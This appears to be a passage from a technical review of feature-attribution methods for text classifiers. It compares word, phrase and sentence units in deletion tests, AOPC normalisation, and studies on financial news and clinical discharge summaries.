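Words did much better than sentences in another test by Zafar and colleagues. They removed the highest-ranked units until the predicted label changed, and measured how much of the text they had removed. With BERT and SHAP, the label changed after they removed 15% of a film review word by word, but only after 61% sentence by sentence. For abstracts the figures were 25% and 55%, and for Wikipedia articles 38% and 57%.

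This test can't show which unit is better, because the best choice of words always does at least as well as the best choice of sentences. Any set of sentences is also a set of words, but a choice of words can leave out the unimportant ones. Zafar and colleagues add that important words are often scattered across a text, so an analyst may have to remove nearly every sentence to get rid of them. Removing words from the middle of sentences also creates unnatural text, which could itself change the label.

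Counting removed units instead of removed words creates the opposite bias, towards large units. In the example with four units, the AOPC was 0.75. If the first two units form one larger unit and the last two another, the drops are 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.85. Treating the whole document as a single unit gives a perfect 1.0, although that explanation contains no information. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) plots the share of words removed to avoid this bias.

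Edin and colleagues found a similar problem when comparing models. A model that relies on one feature gets a higher AOPC than a model that relies on several, even if both explanations are exactly right. They therefore rescale the AOPC between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could give:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

An analyst could calculate these limits exactly for a text of ten sentences by encoding all 1,024 subsets, but for a typical long text has to approximate them by a search. The normalised value measures how close a ranking comes to the best possible ranking of the same units, but it doesn't measure whether those units were a good choice.

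A fairer deletion test uses the same units for every method. Zafar and colleagues' results for sentences can be compared this way. The table shows how much of the text they had to remove before BERT's label changed (lower is better), using three ways to rank sentences.

| Sentence scores from | Reviews | Abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on whole sentences | 61% | 55% | 57% |
| SHAP on tokens, added up | 68% | 62% | 69% |
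| Integrated gradients on tokens, added up | 78% | 60% | 67% |

Scoring whole sentences gave the best result in all 12 cases, both here and for the other three encoders. An analyst who wants sentence scores should therefore compute them directly if possible. The test somewhat favours this method, because both remove whole sentences. SMER had a similar advantage when its word scores did best at predicting the effect of deleting words.

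Deletion tests also have the problem of unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that a test of faithfulness is valid only if training prepared the model for the kind of altered text that the test uses. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how badly a test can fail otherwise. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, an added procedure raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.09 to 0.73, while the model's F1 on ordinary inputs stayed at 58.4. Such procedures work because a model can distinguish the test's shortened texts from ordinary inputs and treat them differently.

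The units that score best on comprehensiveness can differ from those that score best on sufficiency. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared single tokens with pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. They used BERT and BART classifiers on two tasks that involve comparing texts, such as checking a claim against evidence. To make the comparison fair, they removed or kept the same number of tokens for every type of explanation.

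Single tokens did best on comprehensiveness and spans on sufficiency, possibly because removing scattered tokens damages many parts of a text, while keeping a span preserves a readable passage. Spans also helped most when the researchers trained a second model to predict the first model's answers with the help of its explanations. However, the texts were short, and the researchers built the spans by grouping pairs of tokens with a clustering algorithm, so the comparison changes the method as well as the unit size.

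### Words and phrases in financial news

Leave-one-out can miss evidence repeated across words, as it does across sentences. In an example from *Double Trouble* (2021), a classifier labels "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" as positive. Removing any single word leaves the prediction positive with a confidence of 1.0, but removing a phrase might change it.

Buckmann and Hill tested phrases on their classifier for financial news, which applies a logistic head to embeddings from a prompted Llama 2 model. For this test, they reduced the embeddings to ten principal components. They chose 15 positive and 15 negative sentences, and each of them independently marked how positive or negative the words and phrases were. They scored the words by leave-one-out and rescaled the scores within each sentence to a standard deviation of 1.

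The word scores often, but not always, matched the annotations. In a sentence about a loss "compared with" an earlier profit, "compared" got a negative score that the annotators had not given it. Words near an important word sometimes got part of its score, and words that the annotators considered irrelevant rarely scored exactly zero. Buckmann and Hill suspect that most of these problems came from deletions that left the text ungrammatical.

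They therefore used a parser to delete whole grammatical phrases instead. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the first annotator's rose from 0.31 to 0.66, but the model's scores were slightly less stable. When they trained the head on different samples of the same size, the scores varied about 30% more for phrases than for words, and the average score was about 10% further from the average for heads trained on 200 examples.

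Buckmann and Hill are cautious about the higher correlation. Some deletions left texts that made no sense, and others left a clear sentiment but changed the topic, so the annotators found it hard to decide which phrases should have a score. Part of the increase may also come from how rank correlation treats unimportant words. If an annotator gives "of", "the" and "in" the same score of zero, any differences between the model's scores for them lower the correlation. Grouping these words into phrases probably removes much of that noise.

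The test measures agreement with one person's judgement on 30 sentences. It gives a good reason to show phrases to readers of financial news, but it doesn't show that the phrase scores describe the classifier more faithfully.

### Newer encoders and longer documents

Nobody seems to have repeated Zafar and colleagues' full comparison with current embedding models, or on long legal, clinical or financial documents. Most studies of such documents use one unit size. *FinLLM-KG* (2026) scores whole financial articles and uses Kernel SHAP to divide each article's score among its sentences. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) tests token scores using comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

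The best recent evidence from a newer encoder concerns the weaknesses of token-level explanations. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) used 467 discharge summaries of kidney stone patients to train ModernBERT to predict whether a patient had stayed in hospital longer than the median. For 20 summaries, they removed LIME's ten highest-ranked tokens one by one. Removing the first one or two usually lowered the model's confidence sharply, but after three or four, further removals had little effect, so a list of ten tokens includes several that hardly matter.

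The top tokens often included underscores, numbers and words such as "no" and "and". Miok and colleagues recommend using phrases or medical terms instead, which would keep "chronic kidney disease" together, but they didn't test these units. If the classifier relies on underscores, grouping or filtering tokens could hide the problem.

Miok and colleagues also had LIME make 500 shortened versions of an invented patient note. The classifier gave 17.2% of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that were close to nonsense, so it can be confident about broken text. It is less clear how much these broken versions distorted the explanation, because the paper doesn't report the probability for the intact note.

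It is also difficult to test whether explanations of predictions from medical records agree with human judgement. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) evaluates explanations of medical billing codes against passages that annotators marked as evidence for each code. It notes that marking individual words is hard because data are scarce and the work requires medical expertise.

Adding up token scores within larger units does not guarantee a useful result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes tests in which a generative model was given two documents and took its answer from one of them. No highlighting method consistently gave more weight to the document the model had used, and the methods did especially badly on long texts.

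Mixing units of different sizes may work better than using a single size. In an example from Boyle and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini advised against a restaurant for a customer who dislikes raw meat. Sentence scores identified the two relevant sentences. A user then split these into phrases, separating "specialize in steak tartare" from "signature and only dish". The explanation's score on a deletion test rose from 0.77 to 0.96, although the smaller units probably account for some of the increase.

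Boyle and colleagues also had ten people divide texts into units of their choice. Four machine learning experts then compared the resulting explanations with those of two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen, the latter by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. The experts judged the explanations with hand-made units most helpful 64% of the time, compared with 28% for MExGen and 8% for PartitionSHAP. The share for hand-made units was highest, at 75%, on questions that required combining several facts, but four judges are too few for a firm conclusion.
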